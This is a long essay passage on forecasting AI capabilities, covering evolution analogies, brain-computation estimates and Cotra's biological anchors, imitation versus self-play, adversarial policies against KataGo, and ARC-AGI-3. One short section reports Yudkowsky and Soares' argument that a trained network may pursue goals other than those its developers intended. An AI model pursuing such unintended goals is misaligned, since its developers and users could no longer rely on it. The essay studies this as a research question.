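Step 4 also has a difficulty. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same capabilities. Simon and colleagues report a comparable result for image generators, in which networks with quite different architectures turned the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. If models with equal loss generally have equal abilities, those abilities depend little on which of the many possible procedures a model has learned, and the surprises would come mainly from reaching a loss that no earlier model had reached. However, the evidence that equal loss means equal ability comes mostly from easy tasks and may not extend to rare skills.

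### A simple criterion with surprising products

Evolution is a more favourable comparison for this view. Natural selection has a simple criterion, success in leaving offspring, and nobody could have deduced antlers or language from it. Researchers disagree about how closely training resembles evolution. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) treats gradient descent as a form of cumulative selection, but concedes that its variation is not random, because the gradient directs each step. Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under a few assumptions, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness, so computing gradients directly makes the same update far more efficiently. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) finds a larger difference, because training selects from a single pool of variation, the random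 starting weights, whereas evolution keeps producing new variation on top of what it has already built.

These differences do little to show that capabilities are predictable, since knowing the direction of each step does not reveal where a hundred thousand steps will lead. A better reply is that evolution is sometimes predictable. Simon and colleagues mention convergent evolution, in which species that face similar problems arrive at similar solutions. Sharks and dolphins, for example, evolved streamlined bodies separately. A biologist who knew that an animal had to swim fast could have predicted its shape, but could hardly have predicted when that shape would evolve. Similarly, someone who knows that the training text contains a lot of arithmetic can expect a good enough model to learn to add. The comparison with evolution therefore casts more doubt on predicting when a skill will appear,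 or predicting skills that nobody thought to list, than on predicting skills that the data clearly reward.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue by analogy with evolution that a network trained on one objective may pursue something else in new situations. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet people use condoms. The LessWrong post *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* replies that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding. Breeders tend to get the trait they select for, but they have also produced flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe. The breeding analogy therefore implies that the intended trait is more predictable than the evolution analogy suggests, but it offers little help in predicting side effects.

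In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope objects to a different use of the analogy, the inference from humanity's rapid rise that AI will make a similar sudden leap. He argues that humans advanced rapidly once they could pass substantial knowledge to their successors. Before then, most of what an individual learned was lost when it died. AI developers already put their compute into one large training run instead of discarding what millions of short-lived learners have learned, so the human leap is poor evidence about when any leap in AI would happen.

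MIRI's claim about "most possible goals" is closer to the gas comparison, because it is confident about the whole despite ignorance of the details. Physicists have good reason to treat the possible arrangements of molecules in a gas as equally likely. In training, the data and the objective favour some goals over others, so counting the bad goals doesn't show how likely they are. The condom example supports a weaker claim, that a system's goals could differ from those its developers intended.

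### Whether the ignorance is temporary

Those who think capabilities can be predicted reply that the science is unfinished. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight and gradient during training, so the obstacle is complexity rather than missing data. Developers can already use theory, for example, to scale a network's settings so that a learning rate tuned on a small model also works on a large one. In 2025, Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years researchers will have an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems by looking inside even very advanced models.

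Yudkowsky and Soares also think intelligence is probably understandable in principle. But in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a companion page to their book, they guess that the research has come only between a five-thousandth and a fiftieth of the way to being able to deal with AI's main problems. They contrast language models with Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, whose engineers could have explained what every number in it meant.

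One of the results Yudkowsky and Soares admire most comes from the research lab Transluce, which investigated why a Llama model said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Parts of the model associated with dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September were strongly active. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and Bible verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares add that such a repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. Their fractions are guesses about the field around the start of 2025.

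Even if both research programmes succeed, developers may still be unable to predict, before training a model, whether it will have a particular dangerous skill. An MRI for AI examines a model that already exists, so it could reveal such a skill before release but not before training. Learning mechanics could make predictions before training, but Simon and colleagues want it to describe mainly coarse aggregate statistics and say that it should not aim to describe everything.

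A skill that few texts call for has almost no effect on the loss, as with the three-digit sums, and none on an average score if the tests don't include it. Even for tested skills, very different changes can produce the same average. The average over a hundred tasks rises from 50 to 60 percent if every task improves by ten points, and also if ten tasks go from 0 to 100 while the rest stay the same. Ganguli and colleagues warn that large models may develop potentially harmful abilities that smaller ones lacked. Developers who forecast a lower loss have a reason to expect new abilities and to test for dangerous ones, but they can't work out from the forecast which tests to run.

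## The view that the brain shows what parallel computation can reach

Like an artificial neural network, the human brain gets many of its abilities by adjusting connections, and nobody wrote down the procedures it uses. People who stress this similarity argue that a network of simple units has already reached general intelligence at least once, so forecasters have evidence beyond the scaling curves of recent models. They use it to predict how much ability such networks can eventually reach and roughly when. They say little about the loss or which specific skill will come next.

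### From logic units to trained networks

In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, described an idealised neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. A neuron with two inputs that each count for 1 fires only when both are on if its threshold is 2, and when at least one is on if its threshold is 1. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of these neurons could compute logical expressions, but someone had to choose the connections by hand.

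Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, learned the weights on its connections. If it did not fire when it should have, his rule raised the weights on the inputs that were on, and if it fired wrongly, the rule lowered them. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed the limits of a single unit of this kind in 1969. For example, it cannot fire only when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, the unit must not fire when both inputs are off, so θ is above zero. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ are each at least θ. Their sum is then at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on.

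Hidden units, placed between the inputs and the output, remove this limit, but Rosenblatt's rule gave no way to train them. *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes that David Rumelhart and James McClelland edited in 1986, made a solution called backpropagation widely known. It works backwards from the error to find the slope for every weight, including those that lead into hidden units. Developers still compute the gradient this way. MacDonald, in *Connecting to the Past* (1987), cited the two volumes as evidence of renewed interest in "neural-like" systems. Ballard (1987) explained that hidden units matter because they let a network represent regularities that are only implicit in its inputs and outputs. He added that a biologically plausible learning procedure must work for very large numbers of units, and that studies of large systems had so far left hidden units out.

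The researchers of this period, who called themselves connectionists, shared the view of memory set out in *Perspectives in Memory Research* (1988). In this view, information is a pattern of activity across many simple units, and a network stores it by changing the strengths of the connections between them. In *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (1989), Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of backpropagation for such networks, gave their resemblance to the brain as a main reason for studying them. He acknowledged that the units differ from real neurons in many details, but hoped that both follow common principles.

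### A hundred steps in half a second

Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard quantified the comparison in 1982. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and a person recognises a face or a word in about half a second. At five milliseconds per step, that leaves time for about 100 steps in a row, whereas the AI programs of the time needed millions of steps. The brain must therefore do a lot of work at each step, with many neurons active at once. In *Computational Constraints from Biology* (1984), Feldman called this small number of sequential steps the most obvious constraint on how thinking could be organised.

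The number of neurons is also a constraint. Each eye sends the brain about a million fibres. A method that used one unit for every pair of fibres would need about half a trillion units, several times as many as the brain has neurons. The brain recognises a face in few steps, and it has too few neurons to use a separate unit for every combination of inputs.

A single pass through a transformer is also wide and shallow. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each layer applies attention and then a second stage that processes every token separately, so the model produces its next token in 192 main stages. Each stage involves several large matrix multiplications, so it is not equivalent to a neural step.

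Writing out its reasoning gives a language model more sequential steps. Within a pass, results move only from lower layers to higher ones, so the first layers at one token can't use what the last layers computed at the token before. When the model writes a token and reads it back, a result from the top of the network re-enters at the bottom. A thousand tokens of written reasoning give GPT-3 192,000 stages in sequence, while a person who thinks for an hour has time for 720,000 steps of five milliseconds. Each written token passes on little information, at most 17 bits for a choice among 100,000 tokens, but later tokens can also use the internal states computed for earlier ones.

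The 100-step argument therefore explains what kind of skill fits into one pass, and recognition is the clearest case. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky similarly compared GPT-3 to a person who puts no more than a second of thought into each word. Someone who took the 100-step argument seriously could have guessed that a model would do better on long problems if it wrote down its intermediate steps. But researchers seem to have discovered this in GPT-3 only after its release, as Bowman recounts.

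### Three inferences from one example

People use the brain to support three claims that need different evidence.

1. Networks of slow, simple units can learn general abilities, because brains do.
2. The amount of computation in a brain indicates how much a machine will need, and so when machines will match people.
3. Machines can go beyond human ability, because the brain's size and speed reflect the limits of biology.

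The claim that networks can learn general abilities is the most secure, but part of a brain's ability is inherited. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which can carry six billion bits. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, so the genome has less than one bit for every 10,000 synapses and cannot specify the strength of each. The genome can still encode rules for growth and learning, which evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve. Brains therefore show that some combination of inherited design and experience produces general ability, but not that gradient descent on text will produce it.

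### How alike the two kinds of network are

The inference from brains to machines would be stronger if the two formed similar internal representations. To test for this similarity, researchers show the same images or sentences to a person or an animal and to a model. They fit a linear formula that predicts recorded brain activity from the model's activations, then check its predictions on images or sentences left out of the fit.

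In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks that were better at recognising objects also more accurately predicted the responses of neurons in a high-level visual area of the monkey brain, although nobody had trained the networks on brain data. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models in 2021. The best transformers predicted nearly all of the variation that any model could be expected to explain in some brain recordings of people reading or hearing sentences, and models that were better at predicting the next word generally predicted brain activity better.

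Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues challenged the language results in 2024. Brain activity changes slowly, so two recordings made close together look alike whatever the person is reading. If researchers shuffle the recordings before splitting them into fitting and test sets, neighbouring recordings end up in both sets. With this kind of split, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than a language model did. When the team kept neighbouring recordings together, sentence length and position accounted for the apparent success of an untrained model.

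In 2022, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues criticised the vision studies more broadly, arguing that a model can predict a neuron's response without working as the brain does, because many features of natural images occur together. Experiments that separate such features often reveal differences between networks and people. For example, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant's skin. People mostly answered "cat", while standard image networks mostly answered "elephant". The studies as a whole are fair evidence that training on a natural task pushes a network towards some features that brains also use, but weak evidence that networks and brains work in the same way.

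Brains and artificial networks also learn differently. Backpropagation sends precise error signals backwards through the same weights that carried the activity forwards, and neuroscientists have found no circuit that clearly does this. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that small networks can learn even if the error travels back through fixed random weights. But in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that this and other biologically motivated methods did much worse than backpropagation on a large image-recognition task. It is still an open question whether the brain approximates gradient descent.

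The difference in data is easier to measure. By common estimates, a child hears no more than about 100 million words by age 13. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, which is 10,000 times as many. Children also see, touch and act, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in total experience, but people still get much more language ability out of each word. The brain also uses less energy. Running on 20 watts, it uses about 5.6 megawatt-hours in 32 years, whereas David Patterson and colleagues (2021) estimated that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours.

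These differences weaken the inference that a machine will need about as much computation as a brain to do the same thing, but they do not refute the existence proof.

### Counting the brain's operations

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, made the most thorough attempt to put a number on that computation. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. His main method estimates how many operations a computer would need to reproduce the signals that brain cells send each other:

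1. Synapses: 10^14 to 10^15.
2. Signals arriving at each synapse: 0.1 to 1 per second on average.
3. Signals through all synapses: 10^13 to 10^15 per second.
4. Operations per signal: one FLOP if the signal only adds a fixed amount to the next neuron's voltage, and more if the details of the synapse matter. At 100 FLOP per signal, the upper figure becomes 10^17 FLOP per second.

Many earlier estimates assumed about 100 signals per second at each synapse. Carlsmith thinks this is too high because signals take energy. He cites Peter Lennie's calculation that an average of 1.8 signals per second for each neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

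He checked the result in other ways. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with a billion calculations per second, and scaled this up to 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^(−21) joules, so physics limits a 20-watt brain to erasing at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

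Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, and he thought there was less than a 10 percent chance that it would take more than 10^21. Estimates vary widely because nobody knows how much biological detail matters. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's estimates for simulating a brain run from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP per second, depending on whether the simulation models groups of neurons or single molecules. Carlsmith warns that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low figures.

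A lifetime of learning can now be compared with a training run. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. By Carlsmith's central estimate, those totals equal 20 and 500 human lifetimes of brain computation. At the top of his plausible range, a lifetime is 10^26 FLOP, so training GPT-4 used a fifth of a lifetime and training Grok 4 used five lifetimes. If the brain needs 10^21 FLOP per second, a lifetime is 10^30 FLOP, and training Grok 4 used a two-thousandth of that.

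Neither model could fully substitute for an educated adult, so either a human lifetime takes far more computation than the central figure implies, or the models lacked something besides computation. Carlsmith had already stressed the second possibility. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second in 2020, which was above the range he considered plausible for the brain, but nobody had the software to make it do what a brain does. His estimates also left out memory and the speed of moving data, which often limit real computers more than arithmetic does.

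### From brain size to a date

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's figures in a 2020 forecast of "transformative AI", a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much computation it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford it. Since nobody knew the amount, she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI, in a summary of the report, gives these medians and weights:

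| Anchor | What sets the amount of training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, up to 1,000 seconds of experience per lesson | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network, 1,000 to a million seconds per lesson | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
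| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network, a million to a billion seconds per lesson | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is 10,000 times the 10^24 FLOP calculated above. She raised it partly because engineered devices tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because a lower median implied that 2020 models might already be transformative.

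Cotra gives most of the weight to the neural-network anchors. Each is the product of three quantities: the computation the model does per second of experience, the seconds of experience in each lesson, and the number of lessons, which grows with the number of parameters. A "second of experience" is the time the model takes to process what a person would take in during one second, or three to four words of text. A lesson is however much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model improved it. Predicting a word gives feedback almost at once, while running a company might give it only after years. Cotra named the length of a lesson, called the horizon, as her largest source of uncertainty.

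To estimate when transformative AI would arrive, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years up to 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports that these assumptions gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

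### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in 2021. He argued that the arrival date depends on the available hardware, how much people know about building AI, and how much hardware a given level of knowledge requires, and that only the first has a steady trend to extend. He also argued that a brain and a future AI would use computation so differently that the amount one uses can hardly be used to estimate the amount the other needs. He compared this to power use: the brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody thinks we can use that figure to predict how much power the first generally intelligent machine will draw.

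Yudkowsky also tested the idea that progress in algorithms steadily reduces the computation needed for a given result. If that amount halves every two to three years, then someone limited to the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, the program that beat a top professional at Go in 2016, with only 8 to 16 times its computing power. He thought this plainly false, because the methods of 2006 could barely train a network with many layers. New ideas had made possible results that no affordable amount of computation would have achieved before. He expected more such ideas well before 2050, so he thought Cotra's median was predictably too late.

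Karnofsky defended the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. He took Cotra to be estimating the cost of training an enormous model by brute force, a crude approach that would probably work eventually. If people find a cheaper approach, transformative AI will come sooner, so the estimate serves as a rough latest date. That holds only if brute force would work, and Karnofsky acknowledged in his earlier summary that developers might have no practical way to give a model enough attempts at long, difficult tasks.

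### How the forecast has fared

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that Cotra correctly predicted much of how AI would progress but underestimated how fast. It relies on John Crox's comparison of the forecast's assumptions with Epoch AI's later measurements. Cotra was roughly right about the growth of spending and the fall in prices, but she expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent. "Effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computation, grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that the retrospective attributes to the forecast.

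Errors in a growth rate compound. Over five years, growth of 3.6 times a year multiplies compute by about 600, while growth of 10.7 times a year multiplies it by about 140,000. GPT-3 used about 10^23 FLOP, which is about twelve orders of magnitude below the middle of Cotra's anchors. Closing that gap would take 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster rate.

The estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed score fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years because she thought progress would be slower on a transformative task than on a well-defined test. She wrote that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy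 ones, where researchers have already made the simple gains.

The anchors mattered less than the debate about them suggested. According to the retrospective, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the one for a human-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast. In its assessment, Yudkowsky was right that the date would probably be earlier than 2050, since either current methods would succeed soon or people would find better ones. But the break with current methods that he expected had not come by 2026.

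No transformative model has yet arrived to check the anchors against, but the lifetime anchor has been partly tested. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 were equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is about ten times the lifetime anchor's median, and no change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution followed. This result is consistent with the low weight Cotra gave that anchor. It also means that models have used more computation than a generous estimate of what a human brain performs in a lifetime, without learning everything a person learns in that time.

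Older forecasts of this kind have a mixed record. Moravec predicted in 1988 that machines would match people by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) calls this record surprisingly good compared with what most people at the time would probably have said. Its developers no longer use the brain to estimate how much computation is required, however. They extrapolate from the length of the programming tasks that models can complete, because they consider measured performance better evidence than biology.

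### No ceiling at human size

A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and the adult brain has to run on the energy in a person's food. These limits on the brain's size don't apply to a data centre. In 1998 Moravec compared machine ability to water rising over a landscape in which height stands for difficulty. The water had covered the lowlands of arithmetic decades before and was reaching the foothills. This comparison gives no reason for machine ability to stop rising at the highest human level.

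Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), listed physical advantages that machines have over brains. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while processors run at billions of cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at up to about 120 metres per second, and signals in optical fibre travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. These ratios overstate how much faster a machine can think, because a large model needs billions of operations for each token. Commercial language models often write 50 to 100 tokens per second, which is 10 to 20 times as fast as a person reads.

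Since 2023, Hinton has emphasised that identical copies of a digital model can share what they learn directly. People have to pass on knowledge through language, because every brain is wired differently and one person's synaptic strengths would be useless in another's head. He estimates that a sentence carries roughly a hundred bits. Suppose ten copies of the toy model from the first section, all with w = 0, each process a different text, and that nine texts have "hot" after "the kettle is" and one has "cold". The slopes are −0.5 for "hot" and +0.5 for "cold", and their average is −0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, every copy moves its weight to 0.04. The copies are still identical, and each has learned from all ten texts after processing only one. Developers train large models this way, with thousands of chips averaging the slopes for billions or trillions of weights.

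This is a good reason to expect a digital system to know more facts than any person, as language models already do, but a weaker reason to expect better judgement. Identical copies make identical mistakes, and speed helps less when a question can be settled only by a month-long experiment. No brain above human level has been measured, so we cannot use brains to estimate how much ability extra size would add. The African elephant has a larger brain, with about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, and elephants have not developed mathematics. How neurons are organised and what they learn from evidently matter as much as their number.

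### What a brain-sized network would be able to do

The comparison is least useful for predicting specific skills. On Cotra's measure, as Karnofsky reports it, GPT-3 was slightly smaller than a mouse's brain. It could write a passable essay, which no mouse can do, but it couldn't find food or avoid predators. Its text-only training explains the difference better than its size does. A forecaster who knew in 2019 that a network of this size was coming, and predicted its skills from those of mice, would have been almost entirely wrong.

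Skills have also arrived in a different order in computers than in evolution. Animals could see and walk hundreds of millions of years before anyone could play chess or do algebra, yet computers mastered chess while robots still struggled to cross a cluttered room. Moravec proposed in 1988 that perception and movement take a great deal of computation but feel easy to us because evolution has had a very long time to perfect them. His explanation suggests which skills will take a lot of computation to reproduce, but it doesn't give the model size at which any of them will appear.

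Comparison with the brain narrows the date at which machines match people across the board only to a span of decades, and the retrospective on Cotra's forecast shows that a single wrong growth rate can move the estimate by ten years or more. The comparison is more useful against claims of impossibility. The brain is a counterexample to the claim that no network of simple units could ever learn to plan a journey or understand a joke. But the brain has a body, an evolved starting point and a lifetime of experience in the world, so its abilities do not settle whether a network trained mainly on human text can learn the same things.

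## The view that learned systems stay close to human data

A language model learns mainly from text that people wrote, so one might expect its abilities to level off near the best that people can do. Several well-known sceptics hold versions of this view. They predict either that machines will stay near human ability or that they will pass it slowly enough for people to see it coming. These sceptics can accept the scaling laws, because a model could keep getting better at predicting human text and still do only what people already do. Their reasons differ, so evidence against one reason often has no bearing on another.

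### Limits in the method, the data and the world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, expects machines to surpass people eventually but thinks language models are the wrong route. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, and the model never recovers. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.001, this is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005 percent for 10,000. The assumption that the model never recovers is weak, since a model that writes out its reasoning can detect a mistake and go back.

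LeCun also argues that text leaves out things children learn by seeing. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes per second. That comes to roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as all the text used to train the largest language models. The child's data show how objects move and what happens when someone pushes them, which people rarely write down. LeCun therefore wants machines to learn from video and action, and to plan with an internal model of how the world responds.

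The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that neural networks are reliable outside their training data. In 1998 he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. A person who sees 1010 copied as 1010 will copy 1111 as 1111, but the network output 1110. This happened because gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the value of its input, and the last input was always 0, so training never changed the weights attached to it. Marcus has long argued that networks need to be combined with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules to any value. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold*, he thinks developers are now doing this, because recent models rely on tools such as code interpreters.

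François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, objects to treating skill as intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it starts with and how much practice it gets. With enough data, a developer can train a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task, so a high score is weak evidence of intelligence unless we also know what the system was trained on. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he claimed that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". Pretraining is only one stage of training, and he expects other methods to go further.

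Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the limits on AI's effects come mostly from outside the technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, because organisations have to rebuild their work around it and safety-critical fields adopt new tools slowly. Factories took about forty years to get large productivity gains from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings. If developing a drug takes ten years and designing the molecule takes one of them, a machine that designs molecules instantly would still leave nine years of work.

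They also think that some tasks leave little room to improve on human performance. For instance, they expect AI to forecast elections no better than well-trained teams of people, because so much of the outcome is chance. Forecasters are often graded by the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For an event with a true probability of 70 percent, a perfect forecaster averages 0.2100, and a person who says 65 percent averages 0.2125. A more intelligent forecaster could average less than 0.2100 only by finding new information about the event.

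### How an imitator can beat its teachers

The simplest version of this view is that a model trained to imitate people can't do better than the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this by training transformers on transcripts of chess games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and it played at about 1500. With a 500-point gap, the stronger side can expect to win about 95 percent of the points in a match.

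The gain comes from how the model chooses its moves. Suppose that in some position 40 percent of players find the best move and the others split evenly among six mistakes, so that each mistake has 10 percent. A perfect imitator that samples from these probabilities also plays the best move 40 percent of the time. Developers can sharpen the choice by lowering a setting called the temperature, τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 0.25:

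1. The best move gets 0.4^4 = 0.0256.
2. Each mistake gets 0.1^4 = 0.0001, so the six together get 0.0006.
3. The model plays the best move with probability 0.0256 / 0.0262, or about 98 percent.

At each turn, the model in effect plays the move that most of the players it learned from would choose. No single player follows the majority throughout a game, so the model can be better than all of them.

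Voting removes mistakes only if the teachers make different ones. If half of them make the same mistake and 40 percent find the best move, lowering the temperature makes the model repeat that mistake almost every time. This fits another chess result. A model trained on players rated up to 1300 also reached about 1500, the level of an ordinary club player, but one trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the second model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data.

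Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this mechanism skill denoising and describe two more. In skill selection, the teachers are experts in different subjects, and the model learns which expert to imitate on each question, so it can answer both medical and legal questions well even if no single teacher can. In skill generalisation, the model combines what separate experts know. For example, if one expert has written that a painter was born in a certain town and another that the town is in Bavaria, the model may be able to name the painter's home region even though neither expert could. The researchers studied these mechanisms with simulated experts whose knowledge they controlled, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data help.

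A system that learns by imitating people can surpass any one of them, but imitation still limits how capable it can become. At best, it performs roughly as well as a committee of very well-read people, and it still makes the errors they share.

### Learning without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go without seeing any human games. Its training repeated a cycle:

1. A network looks at the position, gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win.
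2. A search uses these outputs to explore about 1,600 continuations. The moves it explores most are usually better than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself with the moves the search prefers, and the rules decide the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's preferences and its estimate comes closer to the actual result.

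AlphaGo Zero's network always has a slightly better player to imitate: itself with time to search. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on expert human games, and it predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network but played worse. AlphaZero, a more general version, learned chess, shogi and Go in the same way. In a 1,000-game chess match, it beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, with 155 wins and 6 losses.

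Self-play removes the ceiling completely where it works, but it needs a perfect simulator, an undisputed winner and millions of cheap games. Mathematics and programming have part of this, because a computer can check an answer, run a program or verify a formal proof. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts. In 1,000 attempts it will produce about five correct solutions, and reinforcement learning can make solutions like these more likely although no person ever wrote one. A problem the model never solves gives it nothing to learn from. (Whether this kind of training adds skills or makes existing ones more dependable is a separate dispute.)

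Experts underestimated how far the method would reach. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao thought International Mathematical Olympiad problems were too hard for AI to solve in real time, partly because nobody could hire enough people to grade the proofs for training. The next month OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 of 42 points on that year's problems, enough for a gold medal. According to the company, three former medallists graded the model's work. Prediction markets had put the chance of such a result in 2025 below 20 percent, under slightly stricter criteria. The Decoder reported that the model used no code interpreter or other symbolic tool, which fits poorly with Marcus's explanation of recent progress. Marcus called the result impressive and asked what it had cost and whether it would transfer to other sciences.

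### Superhuman programs that amateurs can beat

Self-taught programs have given Marcus some of his best evidence. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won with a trap rather than by playing well. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the threat until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the trap and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help.

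The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs that the opponent had never played. Wang and colleagues also found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist it. Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three kinds of defence in 2024, including a different network architecture, and newly trained opponents defeated all of them.

In self-play, a program trains only on positions that it and its recent versions tend to produce, and good players have no reason to build such rings. Positions with these rings were therefore outside KataGo's training data, even though it had played millions of games on the same board. Its average strength was easy to measure and far above any person's, but neither its developers nor its users could have inferred from that strength how it would respond to a strange position. Of the five properties a forecaster might want to predict, self-play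 does least to secure behaviour in new situations.

### ARC-AGI and the learning of new games

Chollet's tests are the most direct attempt to measure how machines handle unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. After OpenAI's o3 model did well on it in December 2024, Chollet wrote, in a comment quoted by Willison (2025), that passing showed "non-zero fluid intelligence" but gave little indication of how close a system was to human intelligence.

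ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of simple video games without instructions. According to *Schema* (2026), each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid, and 25 games are public, 55 are reserved for official tests and 55 are for a competition. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presents the number of actions a player needs as a measure of learning efficiency, so the test bears directly on Chollet's definition of intelligence.

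The score for each level is (human actions / agent's actions)², with a maximum of 1. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Thinking between actions does not affect the score. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the organisers planned to stop agents at five times the number of attempts humans took.

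*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve every game and that the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent. The best at launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 percent, according to The Decoder. Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that models were "reliant on memorization and retrieval" and so could not handle a game they had never seen. A test with Duke University supported his claim. Using software hand-made for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on that game and 0 on an unfamiliar one.

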